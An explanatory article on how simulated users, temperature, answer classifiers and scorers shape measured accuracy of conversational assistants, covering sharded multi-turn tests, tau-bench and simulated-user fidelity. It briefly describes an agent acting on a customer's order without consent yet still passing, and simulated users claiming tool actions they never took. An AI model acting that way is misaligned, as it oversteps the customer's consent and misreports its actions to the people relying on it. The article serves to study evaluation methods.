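# Evaluating language-model assistants with simulated users: how the simulator, the temperature and the classification of answers shape measured accuracy

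## How a simulated conversation becomes an accuracy score

Conversational assistants are language models that people use by exchanging messages with them. Researchers and companies measure how good an assistant is by giving it tasks with known correct outcomes and counting how often it reaches them. In many of these tests, a second language model, called the simulated user, takes the place of the person. A program runs the conversation, usually several times, and other software decides whether the assistant has given an answer and whether the answer is correct. The resulting percentage depends on the simulated user and the software as well as on the assistant.

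### Why something has to play the user

Most tests of language models are lists of questions. MT-Bench, an early and widely imitated test of conversation, is also a list, but each question has a follow-up that its designers wrote in advance. This works as long as the follow-up makes sense whatever the assistant replied, but often the follow-up needs to depend on the reply. For example, a traveller might ask an airline's assistant to move a flight to another city. One assistant might reply that the fare does not allow changes and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one, while another might ask for the reservation number. A single follow-up written in advance would not fit both replies.

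*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a test built at Apple, points out that replaying a recorded conversation cannot show how an assistant performs when the conversation follows from its own decisions. At each turn the recording supplies earlier replies that the assistant did not write, so a misunderstanding in its second reply cannot affect its fifth. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated user, reports that most earlier tests nonetheless relied on fixed prompts, static transcripts or user turns set in advance. According to *MIMESIS* (2026), the path of a conversation depends on the user as well as on the assistant and its software environment, because users supply missing facts, answer questions and react to intermediate results.

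Studies in which people play the user remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowd workers to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants about maths problems or documents the workers wanted to write. The conversations took more than 20 minutes each on average, and collecting them cost around $10,000. Evaluating a tenth assistant would require new conversations, and ratings from a different group of people would not be directly comparable with the old ones.

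A simulated user makes the exercise cheap enough to repeat. Dou and colleagues write the resulting conversation as two alternating draws. At turn t the simulated user produces a message uₜ and the assistant a reply aₜ:

uₜ ~ πᵤ( · | Iᵤ, Sᵤ, Hₜ₋₁)

aₜ ~ πₐ( · | Iₐ, Hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here πᵤ and πₐ are the two models, Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, Sᵤ is the user's writing style, and Iᵤ and Iₐ are the information each side holds. The history appears in both lines, so every reply can alter every later message. Iᵤ and Iₐ have to differ, because if the assistant had everything in Iᵤ from the start, it could finish the task at once and there would be no conversation to test.

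### One arithmetic problem, from task to score

Sharded simulation, one of the two main designs, comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025). It has eight parts: a task, a simulated user, the assistant, a strategy classifier, an answer extractor, a scorer, a stopping rule, and a rule for averaging over runs. A run is one complete simulated conversation on one task.

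The task starts as a complete problem, stated all at once as in an ordinary exam. Laban and Hayashi take an example from GSM8K, a collection of elementary word problems. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and the answer is 60 / 12 = 5 hours. To turn the problem into a conversation, the researchers split it into shards, each with one piece of information. The first shard always states the overall aim, which here is to find how long it will be before Jay is ready. Four more cover the sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. Together the shards contain all the information in the original problem, so its reference answer still applies.

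The simulated user is a language model whose prompt contains all the shards, a record of which ones it has already revealed, and the conversation so far. The model is instructed to act like a lazy person in a hurry. It may reveal at most one shard per message, and must include all of that shard's information, rephrased conversationally. It may not ask questions. If the assistant asks about something that no shard covers, the simulated user replies with something like "I don't know". After the first shard, it can reveal the others in any order, because assistants often ask about a particular detail. With a fixed order, it could end up answering a question about Jay's speed with information about his sister.

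The assistant receives much less. For maths problems, its system prompt is a single sentence telling it that it will be solving such problems. It is not told that the information will arrive in pieces or advised to ask questions before answering, because Laban and Hayashi wanted to observe its default behaviour.

Suppose the simulated user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the assistant asks how many snowballs he needs. The strategy classifier, also a language model, labels this reply a clarification, one of seven possible types, so there is no answer to score. The simulated user replies that Jay wants 60. The assistant asks how fast he makes them, and the simulated user says 20 an hour. The assistant divides 60 by 20 and answers, with a line or two of working, that Jay needs 3 hours.

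This time the strategy classifier labels the reply an "answer attempt", meaning that it contains a complete answer that software can extract and score. The answer extractor, another language model, then copies out only the answer, word for word. This step is needed because assistants tend to surround their answers with explanations and follow-up questions, and a scorer given the whole reply could not tell which of 60, 20 and 3 was the answer. The scorer for maths problems, which uses no language model, strips the formatting from the extracted number and checks whether it exactly matches the reference answer. (For programming tasks the scorer runs the code against test cases, and for database queries it runs the query and compares the results.) The extracted answer is 3 and the reference answer is 5, so the attempt fails. The assistant's arithmetic was correct for the facts it had, but it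 wrongly treated those facts as complete.

The run continues because a conversation ends only when an answer attempt is correct, or when a new turn begins and the simulated user has no shards left. Two shards remain here. The simulated user's next message adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. It doesn't correct the answer of 3 hours, because the simulated user's prompt does not include the scorer's verdict. The assistant subtracts 8 melted snowballs an hour from Jay's output and answers "5 hours". The reply passes through the classifier, the extractor and the scorer, the numbers match, and the run ends with a score of 100 before the sister is ever mentioned.

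A second run of the same task may go differently, because both models choose their words partly at random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step computes a number zᵢ for every candidate i. It then picks candidate i with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model draws from its probabilities as they stand. Lower values favour the likelier candidates: two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1 move to about 69% and 31% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, by convention, the model always takes the most probable word. The assistant and the simulated user each have their own temperature. A few words can be enough to change the course of a run. If the assistant's third reply had opened with a question about whether anything slows Jay down, the melting would have come out before any answer did.

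Laban and Hayashi therefore repeat each task N times and take the mean of the scores:

P̄ = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

In a maths task each S is 0 or 100. If seven out of ten runs end with "5 hours", the snowball problem scores 70. The assistant's score in a table of results is the average of these problem scores over the whole set.

### τ-bench and the final state of a database

In the other main design, the score depends on what an assistant does to a set of records. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) pairs a simulated customer with an agent, here an assistant that can call software tools as well as write messages. The benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and has 165 tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each business has an invented database. The shop's holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds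 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent reads and changes these records through its tools and must follow a written company policy.

The tools enforce only part of that policy. For example, they reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but the airline's booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters. The agent has to work out from the policy how many bags this passenger may check for free.

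The simulated user works from an instruction that the agent cannot see, and it can see the messages but not the agent's tool calls. In one retail task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Shop policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order. Under the instruction, if Mei can only do one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes her as sad, in debt and very brief.

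A run ends when the simulated user issues a reserved stop marker. The agent has at most 30 actions, and both messages and tool calls count towards the limit. The score is then the product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to a target database, and 0 otherwise. Human annotators define the target by listing the changes a correct agent would make. The second factor is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the task requires, and 0 otherwise. For Mei Davis, the only correct change is the return of the water bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit card, and the agent's messages to her must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent's phrasing and the records it looks up don't affect the score. An agent that processes the return correctly but never mentions 41.64 scores 0. Yao and colleagues average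 these scores over runs and tasks, and also report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task.

This arrangement needs no strategy classifier or answer extractor, so there are two fewer places where a language model could misjudge a reply. However, the task writers must make sure that each instruction leaves exactly one acceptable outcome. If an instruction didn't specify a payment method, the simulated user might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and an agent that did what the user asked would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote instructions that proved ambiguous. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the tasks with few or no successes for faults.

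An agent can behave badly and still pass even a well-written task. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary for good service but not sufficient. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without first getting Mei's explicit consent would break the shop's policy and still score 1. This method, which *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls final-state evaluation, also leaves out efficiency and the quality of the interaction. To score the steps an agent takes, Lu and colleagues specify milestones, which are events that must occur in a run, and minefields, which are events that must not. A run that triggers a minefield scores 0 whatever else it achieved.

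A mistake during a conversation can matter much more in τ-bench than in sharded simulation. Jay's assistant could say "3 hours" without lowering its score, because a later attempt was correct. If Mei's agent exchanges the pet bed first, the order's status changes to "exchange requested", the policy then forbids a return, and no later message can make the run succeed.

τ-bench has two successors. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the simulated user tools of its own. Their new telecom domain has 114 tasks in which a customer's phone has stopped working properly, and some of the repairs are ones that only the customer can make. The agent cannot switch off airplane mode itself, for example, and has to get the customer to do it. Checks on the final state, such as whether the phone's service status reads "connected", decide success. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which Sierra released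 on 18 March 2026, adds a banking domain where the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. It also corrects a number of the older tasks, some of which listed the wrong expected actions. Harbor's *tau3-bench*, a packaged version for running the test, counts 375 tasks across the four domains. For spoken conversation there is *τ-Voice*, whose simulated caller can interrupt the agent and phone in from a noisy café. In the banking domain, as in the original design, success still depends on whether the right changes reach the database.

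### Whose score it is

The two original experiments differ in nearly every setting that stands behind their percentages.

| Setting | Laban and Hayashi | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that plays the user | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 (version 0613) |
| Temperature of the assistant | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature of the simulated user | 1 | 1 |
| Runs per task | 10 | at least 3 |
| What the scorer examines | each answer attempt | final database and required information |

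A different choice in any of these rows, or in the prompts behind them, can change the result for the same assistant. If the stopping rule had ended Jay's conversation at the first answer attempt, the run would have scored 0 instead of 100, with the same assistant replies up to that point. An extractor that copied the 12 snowballs an hour from the last reply, instead of the 5 hours, would also have produced a 0. A simulated user that mentioned the melting one turn earlier might have prevented the assistant's wrong answer. Readers of published results often cannot check these choices. Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard* announcement says that developers rarely share the prompts, experimental set-ups and inference settings behind their scores, which makes fair comparison difficult.

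In statistical terms, the average over runs estimates an expected value:

E[ S | assistant, simulated user, both temperatures, classifier, extractor, scorer, stopping rule ]

The expected accuracy is an average over every conversation the assistant and the simulated user might have had. In τ-bench, the tools and the policy replace the classifier and the extractor among the components that affect it. In both designs, the accuracy depends on the rest of the evaluation setup as well as the assistant.

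## The sharded-conversation experiment and its controls

Laban and Hayashi designed sharded simulation to test whether assistants do worse when they receive the same information in pieces. With Yingbo Zhou and Jennifer Neville, they ran fifteen language models on about 600 tasks and published the results in May 2025. On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received a task over several turns than when they received it in one message.

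Earlier multi-turn tests could not measure such a loss because their tasks differed from those in the single-turn tests. Most were also episodic, Laban and Hayashi's word for conversations in which each turn sets a subtask that a grader can mark separately. Jay's snowball problem is not episodic, because it has one answer, and a new fact about the melting changes that answer.

### How an instruction becomes shards

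The comparison is fair only if the shards ask for exactly what the original instruction asked for. To make this precise, Laban and Hayashi write an instruction q as an overall goal g and the details c that settle the answer:

I(q) = [g, (c₁, …, cₘ)]

Two instructions with the same I have the same correct answer, whatever their wording. A sharded version q′ = [s₁, …, sₖ] is valid if it has five properties:

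- Information preservation: I(q′) = I(q), so the shards contain everything that the answer depends on.
- Clear initial intent: the first shard, s₁, states the goal.
- Order insensitivity: after s₁, the shards give the same information in any order, so none of them can rely on another having come before it.
- Maximal sharding: k is as large as possible, with one piece of information per shard.
- Minimal transformation: the shards stay close to the original wording and don't simplify or interpret it.

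Maximal sharding produces a simulated user who reveals unusually little at a time. Laban and Hayashi concede that such small pieces are unrealistic and might unfairly disadvantage the assistant, and they ran a separate experiment on the size of the pieces.

A language model does most of the splitting. It first marks segments of the instruction that each hold one fact, and instructions with fewer than three segments are excluded. It then rewrites the segments so that each makes sense alone. For example, a request for stadiums that held concerts "in both 2014 and 2015" yields the segment "and 2015", which the model turns into a sentence about concerts in 2015. The model also moves the goal to the front.

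The rewriting can lose information. The prompt for checking coverage gives an example, a request for Asian countries with more people than any country in Africa. The shards in the example say to compare the populations but omit that the Asian one should be larger. To catch such faults, Laban and Hayashi also tested each sharded instruction in simulation. They ran the original instruction ten times (FULL), all the shards in one bulleted message ten times (CONCAT), and the same list with every shard after the first in random order ten times (shuffled CONCAT). An instruction stayed in the set only if

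P̄(CONCAT) ≥ 0.8 × P̄(FULL) and P̄(shuffled CONCAT) ≥ 0.8 × P̄(FULL)

where P̄ is the mean score over the ten runs. If the model solved the original snowball problem in all ten runs, it had to solve both bulleted versions in at least eight. The shuffled version tests order insensitivity, since a shard that depends on an earlier one becomes confusing when it moves.

Two of the researchers then read every remaining instruction and edited or rejected it. They merged and reworded shards until each resembled something a person might say in one turn. Preparing 100 instructions took about three hours of human work.

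This procedure favours tasks with several separable requirements. HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems, yielded only 45 usable instructions because most of the others were too simple to split. Laban and Hayashi left out the easy category of Spider, a collection of database questions, for the same reason. The 39% therefore applies to requests with at least three parts, and a large share of the requests people make to assistants have fewer.

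### Six tasks, fifteen models and a 39% fall

The instructions cover six kinds of task. The last three columns of the table average the scores (on a scale from 0 to 100) that Laban and Hayashi report for the individual models.

| Task | Source of the instructions | Number | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | HumanEval, LiveCodeBench | 100 | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | Spider | 107 | 88 | 81 | 36 |
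| Calls to software tools | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 105 | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Arithmetic word problems | GSM8K | 103 | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for tables | ToTTo | 120 | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries with citations | Summary of a Haystack | 92 | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Answers to the first four tasks are either right or wrong. Captions get a BLEU score, which measures how much their wording overlaps with captions written by people, and a language model grades the summaries for coverage and correct citation. Scores on both scales tend to be low, and a caption score of 36 does not mean that 36% of the captions were correct.

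The fifteen models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of early 2025. Each model was run ten times on each instruction in each of the three conditions, except that two models were not tested on the summaries because their context windows were too short. The experiment produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost around $5,000, about half of what Dou and colleagues spent on 909 conversations with people.

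CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, while SHARDED scores averaged 61%. Of the 88 combinations of model and task, 87 had a lower score in SHARDED than in FULL. The exception was Command-A's captions, where the score rose only from 27.7 to 27.9. The models lost accuracy even though SHARDED scoring counts the best of several answer attempts, while FULL allows only one.

The 39% is a relative fall. Laban and Hayashi divide the SHARDED score by the FULL score for each model and task, then average the ratios. GPT-4.1 scored 96.6 on Python functions in FULL and 72.6 in SHARDED, a loss of 24 points or 25%. Its summary score fell from 26.5 to 13.3, a loss of only 13 points but 50%. The average gives both percentages equal weight, so losing a few points on a low-scoring task can affect it more than losing many points on a high-scoring one. In percentage points, the average over all models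 and tasks fell by about 27, from 66.5 to 39.6. The paper's introduction describes a drop of 25 points, from 90 to 65, but no model scored near 90 on captions or summaries.

The comparison between strong and weak models also depends on whether losses are measured in relative terms or in points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-8B kept similar shares of their FULL performance, 64.5% and 62.5%, but Gemini lost about 31 points and Llama about 19, because Llama's FULL score was lower. The two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, keeping 64.1% and 60.8%. For most models, the best runs remained fairly good, but results became much less consistent from run to run.

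### What CONCAT rules out

CONCAT uses the same shards as SHARDED, but sends them together. If the splitting had lost facts or the choppy phrasing had confused the models, CONCAT scores would have dropped too. They were 95.1% of FULL scores, so neither problem can explain much of the drop in SHARDED scores. The filter guaranteed part of this result by first removing instructions on which CONCAT did badly. However, it cannot explain the gap between CONCAT and SHARDED, because both use the same remaining instructions.

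Scores in the table are lower in CONCAT than in FULL on two tasks, by about 6 points on Python functions and 7 on database queries. For those tasks, part of the fall from FULL to SHARDED comes from the change of form. With CONCAT as the baseline, the overall loss is roughly 36% instead of 39%, because 61 is about 64% of 95.1.

CONCAT tests the shards as the researchers wrote them, but in SHARDED the assistant usually sees the simulated user's rewording instead. If the simulated user turned "2 melt every 15 minutes" into "some of them melt", the problem would become unsolvable, and the CONCAT score would show nothing wrong. (Laban and Hayashi also read a sample of the conversations for errors of this kind and found few.)

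In the caption and summary tasks, no language model plays the user, and the program delivers each shard unchanged. Scores still fell by about a third, from 36 to 24 and from 22 to 14, so rewording can't be the whole explanation. Its share of the loss on the other four tasks remains unknown. Sending the simulated user's actual messages to a fresh assistant as a list in a single message would measure that share, but none of Laban and Hayashi's five conditions does this.

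Several other things change between CONCAT and SHARDED. The assistant has to reply before it has all the information, its own replies become part of its later input, and it isn't told that more information is coming. Laban and Hayashi's further experiments separate the effects of some of these changes.

### Fewer pieces, reminders and a task without loss

The gradual-sharding experiment varied the number of messages used to give each instruction while keeping the problem the same. Laban and Hayashi took 31 instructions that each had eight shards and had GPT-4o merge the shards into versions with seven, six and so on down to two. Both models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, became much less reliable as soon as there were two messages. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs grew from 19 points with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight.

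The effect therefore does not require extreme fragmentation. This matters for realism because Herlihy and colleagues, whom Laban and Hayashi cite, found that slightly incomplete instructions were as common in public chat logs as severely incomplete ones. But the experiment does not show that every two-turn conversation goes wrong. Instructions with eight shards are more complicated than the average in the main experiment, and even the two-message versions put several requirements in each message, so a short request with one follow-up detail might cause no trouble.

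Two more conditions, RECAP and SNOWBALL, tested whether reminders help. RECAP adds a final message to a SHARDED conversation, telling the assistant that its earlier solutions were wrong, listing everything the user has said, and asking for another attempt. In SNOWBALL, every user message repeats all the previous ones before adding a new shard. Both conditions repeat the simulated user's reworded messages, including any mistakes in them. The scores are averages over the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

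| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

RECAP recovered 44% of the difference between SHARDED and FULL for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. SNOWBALL recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. Laban and Hayashi consider SNOWBALL the more realistic remedy, because software between a user and an assistant can repeat old messages but cannot predict which message will be the last.

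The final message in RECAP gives the assistant the whole task in one place, as in CONCAT, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than in CONCAT and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The gap could come from the wording of the messages, from the earlier conversation, which includes the assistant's own failed answers, or from both. If the wording is mostly sound, the earlier conversation lowers accuracy even after the user has repeated everything.

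Warning the assistant made little difference on average. Laban and Hayashi added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that the assistant could ask for clarification. Its average score in SHARDED rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score on Python functions rose from 61.3 to 68.0, but its score on calls to software tools fell from 65.0 to 59.0.

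Translation was the only task on which splitting did not lower scores. It used 30 German documents of ten sentences each. The user supplied two sentences per turn, and the assistant translated everything received so far. GPT-4o-mini's BLEU score was 41.7 in FULL and 42.1 in SHARDED, and GPT-4o's rose from 35.9 to 40.9. Evidently, spreading a task over five turns is not harmful in itself. A translator can finish the first two sentences and keep them unchanged when the next two arrive, because the early reply contains no guesses that later turns prove wrong. In a database query, by contrast, one more condition can change the structure of the whole query.

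Based on this contrast, Laban and Hayashi propose that losses are likely when the assistant has to produce something new, the request has several requirements, and each new requirement affects the entire answer. The translation result fits this account but supports it only weakly, because it comes from two models and 30 documents, and BLEU is poor at detecting faults that only show across a whole document, such as a term translated in two different ways.

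### Unreliable models or misread users

Laban and Hayashi attribute the loss to the models. In their account, an assistant that lacks information fills the gaps with assumptions, gives a full answer too early, and then relies on that answer even when new facts contradict it. In one of their published conversations, the task is to find the total calories in 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, each with a third of the calories of the normal size. Before it was given any of these details, Llama-3.1-8B invented four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and added up their calories. It kept the invented pastries for several turns. Near the end it correctly calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls, and in its last reply 45,000 for the muffins, but it gave 45,000 as the answer instead of adding the two.

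Correct Python programs from SHARDED runs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 in FULL, which suggests that models patched their earlier attempts instead of starting again. Models also used information from different turns unevenly. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, and only 8% each to documents from the second and third.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and what models infer. They separate working out what the user wants from carrying it out. If C is the conversation so far, R a reply and i a possible intention of the user, then

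P(R | C) = Σᵢ P(R | i) × P(i | C)

The factor P(R | i) represents the model's ability to do a clearly defined task, and P(i | C) represents its guess about which task the user has in mind. On this view, the ability stays intact during a long conversation, but the guess goes wrong. Users leave out details, and a model trained to be helpful fills in what an average user would probably want. Told only that Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, the assistant answers "3 hours" because most people who supply those two numbers want them divided. When the simulated user then mentions melting without saying that the answer was wrong, the model may treat the lack of correction as approval.

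Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training cannot remove this ambiguity, because the missing information is simply not in the conversation. As evidence, they point out that strong and weak models lost similar proportions in the original experiment. (They put the loss at about 60%, but that is the share of performance the models kept.)

To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues placed another language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation, rewrites it as one complete request and sends that to the assistant. It follows a short list of rules, which a separate model derived by comparing failed SHARDED conversations with successful single-turn prompts for the same tasks. Liu and colleagues used five examples per task to derive the rules and removed those examples from the test. They ran three assistants on the four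 right-or-wrong tasks, five times each.

| Assistant | FULL | SHARDED | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The FULL figure for GPT-5.2 is the mean of its four task scores. The paper prints 92.7.)

The mediator recovered around 60% of the loss for each assistant. Simpler aids helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A summary of the conversation raised its score to 54.7, and a memory system that retrieves facts the user mentioned earlier raised it to 56.5, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main problem. In the original experiment, the simulated user chose each shard to suit the conversation. Liu and colleagues instead fixed the shards in a logical sequence, and scores still fell sharply, so the drop doesn't depend on the simulated user choosing the order.

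The mediator's success does not establish that misread intentions are the cause, though, because the mediator both clarifies the request and removes the assistant's earlier replies. Removing those replies would by itself help an assistant that relies too heavily on them. One of the mediator's published rules is to collect the facts provided by the user while ignoring the assistant's responses and speculative examples. Laban and Hayashi's account would suggest the same remedy. They advise people to have a confused assistant consolidate everything they have told it, and to paste the result into a new conversation.

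Another weakness of the argument from missing information is that it holds only for the early turns, when nobody could know about the melting. By the last turn of a SHARDED conversation, the user has revealed every shard, and the assistant usually answers correctly when it gets the same shards in a single message. Any remaining ambiguity is about how the facts relate to the assistant's own guesses. The experiment also does not test the claim about individual habits of expression, because one simulated user with one set of instructions plays every user.

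In both accounts, the assistant guesses early and then fails to revise the guess. The disagreement is partly about what is responsible. Laban and Hayashi blame the model for this failure, whereas Liu and colleagues see a reasonable guess that nobody corrected. The simulated user almost never objects to a guess like "3 hours", though a person quite possibly would.

### Training models to close the gap

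Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, removed most of the loss by training five open models on sharded arithmetic problems. Training would not have this effect if the loss were a limit on what a conversation can convey. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a model that solves a problem in CONCAT already has the ability it needs, so it could act as its own teacher.

Their method has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations to hold back while facts are missing, to ask for a specific fact where it can, and to answer once it has everything. In the second, two copies of the model work on the same problem. The teacher copy, which stays fixed, receives all the shards in one message and writes an answer. The student copy goes through the conversation turn by turn and writes its own intermediate replies. At the last turn, training adjusts the student so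 that its probabilities for each word of the answer match the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is

L = (1 / |Y|) Σₜ JS(pₜ, qₜ)

where Y is the set of token positions in the answer, pₜ and qₜ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token at position t, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The teacher and the student have the same information at that point, so any difference between them comes from the way it arrived.

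Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on the arithmetic problems from the original benchmark. The last column gives the share of the original difference between CONCAT and SHARDED that training removed.

| Model | CONCAT before training | SHARDED before | SHARDED after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
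| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

Single-turn scores stayed within 4.4 points of their old values for the four larger models. The gain for the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, came with a loss of 7.6 points in CONCAT.

These results contradict the claim that better training cannot help, because the trained assistants improved without a mediator or any knowledge of the user's habits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage, learning to wait, raised the SHARDED score from 44.7 to 55.6. The second stage, learning to answer at the end of a conversation as the model would have answered a single message, raised it to 71.7. Most of the improvement came from the second stage, which supports Laban and Hayashi's view that models handle a conversation badly even when it contains everything they need.

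The models may also have learned patterns specific to this test, because Chen and colleagues made their training problems with the same sharding procedure, and a similar simulated user delivered the shards in the evaluation. Their models did improve on database queries and software calls after brief additional training on those tasks. Phi-4, for example, went from 38.5 to 82.2 on database queries. On software calls it reached 89.0, above its original CONCAT score of 67.3, because the extra training also fixed formatting errors unrelated to conversation. In a small trial with a simulated user who gave false values and later corrected them, the trained Llama-3.1-8B was about as accurate as with a cooperative one.

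### Results with newer models

The scores of the original fifteen models are now a historical record. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, chose the study as one of its two outstanding papers of 2026. According to *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026), the award committee discussed concerns about "dated models" but considered the method and conclusions still relevant to the state of the art.

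Later tests support the committee's view that the effect exists. According to The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban and his team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Results improved most on writing Python functions, where some models lost only 10–20%. The real improvement may be smaller than the two averages suggest, because The Decoder describes the new figure as comparing SHARDED with CONCAT, while the 39% compares SHARDED with FULL. Measured against CONCAT, the old loss was roughly 36%.

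Liu and colleagues report a larger drop for GPT-5.2, a relative fall of 47% on four tasks. GPT-5.2 scored about 4 points higher than the much older GPT-4o-mini in FULL but lower in SHARDED (48.5 against 53.6), so a higher single-turn score does not guarantee a higher score in conversation. The two reports differ in their tasks, their baseline and the number of models they average over, so the figures of 33% and 47% do not conflict. Because the results vary this much, a single percentage cannot replace a test of the particular assistant in question.

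## Which model plays the user, and how well it keeps to its role

In the original experiments, GPT-4o-mini played the user who revealed the facts about Jay's snowballs, and GPT-4 played Mei Davis. Another model with the same instructions might answer the assistant's questions differently or volunteer more information than the assistant requested, which would change the test. Role fidelity is the degree to which a simulated user follows its instructions. It is separate from realism, because a model can follow every instruction and still behave unlike any real customer.

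### What the instructions contain and how models break them

A simulated user in the τ-bench family works from two sets of instructions. The first is specific to the task and describes the customer's personality and goal, and which facts the customer does and doesn't know. The second is the same for every task and requires the model to wait for the agent's questions before giving details, to invent nothing, and to continue until it has reached the goal. In the telecom domain, the simulated customer also has a phone to operate and may report only what its tools show.

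Models depart from such instructions in several ways. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, and Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, give examples of most of them:

- Telling too early. One simulated telecom customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number, before the agent had asked for either.
- Inventing facts. Another announced that it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. In a different conversation the simulated customer reported that a picture message had gone through, although the last check had failed.
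- Drifting from the goal. A simulated traveller had to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. When Monday failed, it asked for Friday.
- Stopping early, with part of the goal still undone.
- Distorting a fact while rewording it, so that the assistant never receives the information it needs.

Telling too early usually makes the agent's job easier. The other departures can make success impossible, and the failure then counts against the agent.

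### One agent and seven simulated users

Jain and Sandhu kept the agent, GPT-5.5, fixed and changed only the simulated user. Seven models each played the customer once in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, for a total of 2,625 conversations. The tasks covered four domains: 114 in telecom, 114 in retail, 97 in banking and 50 in airline.

To measure role fidelity, Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 write a checklist of four to eight criteria for each task. Every criterion concerns only the user's behaviour and has to quote the passage of the instructions that it rests on. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the checklists. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations, without being told which model had played the customer. If cᵢ₁ to cᵢₘ are the criteria that apply to conversation i, its score is

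fᵢ = 1[cᵢ₁ passes] × 1[cᵢ₂ passes] × … × 1[cᵢₘ passes]

where each factor is 1 if the criterion passes and 0 if it fails. The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the average over all N conversations:

UFS = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

A conversation scores 0 if the simulated user fails even one criterion. This standard is strict because the tasks have 5.7 criteria on average. A simulated user that met each criterion with 95% probability, independently of the others, would have a UFS of only about 0.75.

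In the table, the reward is τ-bench's usual pass or fail for the agent. The overall reward and the UFS are averages of the four domain scores.

| Simulated user | Agent's reward, overall | Agent's reward, retail | UFS | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | .886 | .864 | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .851 | .778 | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | .860 | .612 | $0.025 |
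| Gemma 4 31B | .737 | .763 | .845 | $0.018 |
| Gemma 4 26B | .720 | .728 | .759 | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .720 | .719 | .752 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .644 | .588 | .599 | $0.014 |

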